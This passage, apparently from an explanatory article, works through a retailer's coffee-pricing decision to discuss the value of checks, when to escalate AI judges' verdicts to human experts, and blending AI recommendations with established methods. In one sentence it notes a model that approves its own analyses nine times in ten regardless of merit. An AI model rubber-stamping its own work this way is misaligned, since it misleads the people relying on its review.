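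A test's value also depends on which type of error it makes. A test that is right on 95% of good deals and 65% of bad ones is worth $1.78 million. One that is right on 65% of good deals and 95% of bad ones is worth only $0.94 million, because the retailer has more to lose here by missing good deals than by making bad ones.

These calculations assume that the test's result depends on whether the deal is good. If the retailer asks a model to review its own analyses and the model approves nine out of ten regardless of whether the deal is good or bad, the review is worth nothing. The 80% also has to come from a record of how the test performed on similar questions, and few companies keep one. A rough guess can still be useful for small decisions. If extending the coffee cut could lose $50,000, a ten-minute phone call with a 1% chance of preventing that loss is worth $500.

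### When to pass the question to a person

AI models can do many of these checks cheaply, so a company has to decide which ones need a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) presents a procedure that accepts an AI judge's verdict only when the judge's estimated confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to another judge. The procedure guarantees that the verdicts it accepts agree with human judges at a chosen rate. It was often more precise than using the strongest judge for every question, and it cost less.

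An AI judge can match people's choices and still be wrong. If the managers tend to prefer long reports with charts, a judge that reliably matches their choices will rate those reports higher too. Guarantees of agreement also generally hold only for questions like those used to set the cut-off, and a company's largest decisions may not resemble its past ones.

A company that can estimate the cost of a mistake can set its own cut-off. Suppose a wrong decision costs $20,000, and an expert costs $500 and is right 95% of the time. If the AI judge is right a share p of the time, asking the expert pays off when:

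(0.95 − p) × $20,000 > $500, so p < 92.5%

If a mistake costs only $2,000, the cut-off falls to 70%, so the same AI verdict could be good enough for one store's coffee order but not for an order covering 380 stores.

A person won't always do better. In Gao and Xiao's project, the AI reviewer found the substantive errors before the people who looked at the same files. The retailer should probably give a person the questions where that person knows something that isn't in the files, such as whether the rival closed, and those that only a person has the authority to decide. The person will also need less time if given the two conflicting claims and the relevant file instead of three full reports.

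A company can also give an AI recommendation partial weight. In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the action is a blend of the AI's recommendation and an established method that the company has already validated:

action = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × established method

If the usual order is 10,000 packs, the AI recommends 16,000 and the weight on its recommendation, w, is 0.25, the retailer orders 11,500. The weight rises and falls with evidence about the AI's reliability, and Dixon treats the model's stated confidence as separate from trust. In simulations, this policy beat five simpler rules when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was consistently poor, a simple rule that pulled decisions back towards the established method did better. The policy had an advantage in these tests because Dixon scored all the rules on the objective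 the policy was built to maximize. Blending also works better for quantities than for yes-or-no choices.

### When no check is possible

Some decisive points can't be settled beforehand, such as whether shoppers will still buy more coffee once they are used to the lower price. In that case, the retailer can look for a reversible version of the decision. Suppose it could rent the roastery for a year with an option to buy. It would lose only $1 million if the deal turned out badly and still gain $10 million if it went well. The average value would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or $5.6 million, which is more than the $4.16 million from buying after a favorable test.

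This works only if the managers notice the failure and act on it. If they keep the roastery in half of the cases where it fails, and lose the full $8 million each time, the average falls to $4.2 million, and the option to undo is worth hardly more than the test. The retailer should therefore decide, before it signs, what result would make it withdraw.

A second coffee trial could use 20 stores drawn at random from those where no nearby competitor has closed. It should measure profit on the whole basket, since the analyses disagreed the first time about which measure to use. The trial wouldn't be perfectly reversible, because customers may resent the price going back up.

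Other disagreements are about values rather than facts. For these, *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an open question into a tree of smaller ones. Each option for a smaller question commits the user to an assumption, a way of framing the question or a value, and each path through the tree ends in an answer. Users can change their choices and see how the answer changes. AI checkers look for problems such as missing options, vague steps and options that commit the user to more than their wording suggests, and another agent fixes the problems they find.

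Ye and colleagues tested it with 15 students on philosophy questions, poems, and how an AI assistant should answer a risky or controversial request. In the philosophy group, five people each developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the tree and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganized the essay, and one added open questions. One participant said ChatGPT's answers were "more muddled", while another worried about "losing the plot" in the tree.

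All the participants used ChatGPT or another standard method first, so some of the revisions may have come from spending more time on the question. The study also can't show that the revised positions were better, and nobody has tested the system on business decisions. The philosophy trees had about 140 possible answers on average, which is more than a management team would want to read.

The retailer could draw a much smaller tree by hand. Its first question might be whether own-brand coffee is meant to earn a profit, bring people into the stores or give poorer customers an affordable staple. The first two answers lead back to facts that the managers can check. If the answer is the third, the managers have to decide whether cheaper coffee is worth the lost profit, and they should write down their reasons. With a pack that costs $6, the price cut loses between 16% and 20.5% of the profit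 on coffee, before counting anything else that shoppers buy.
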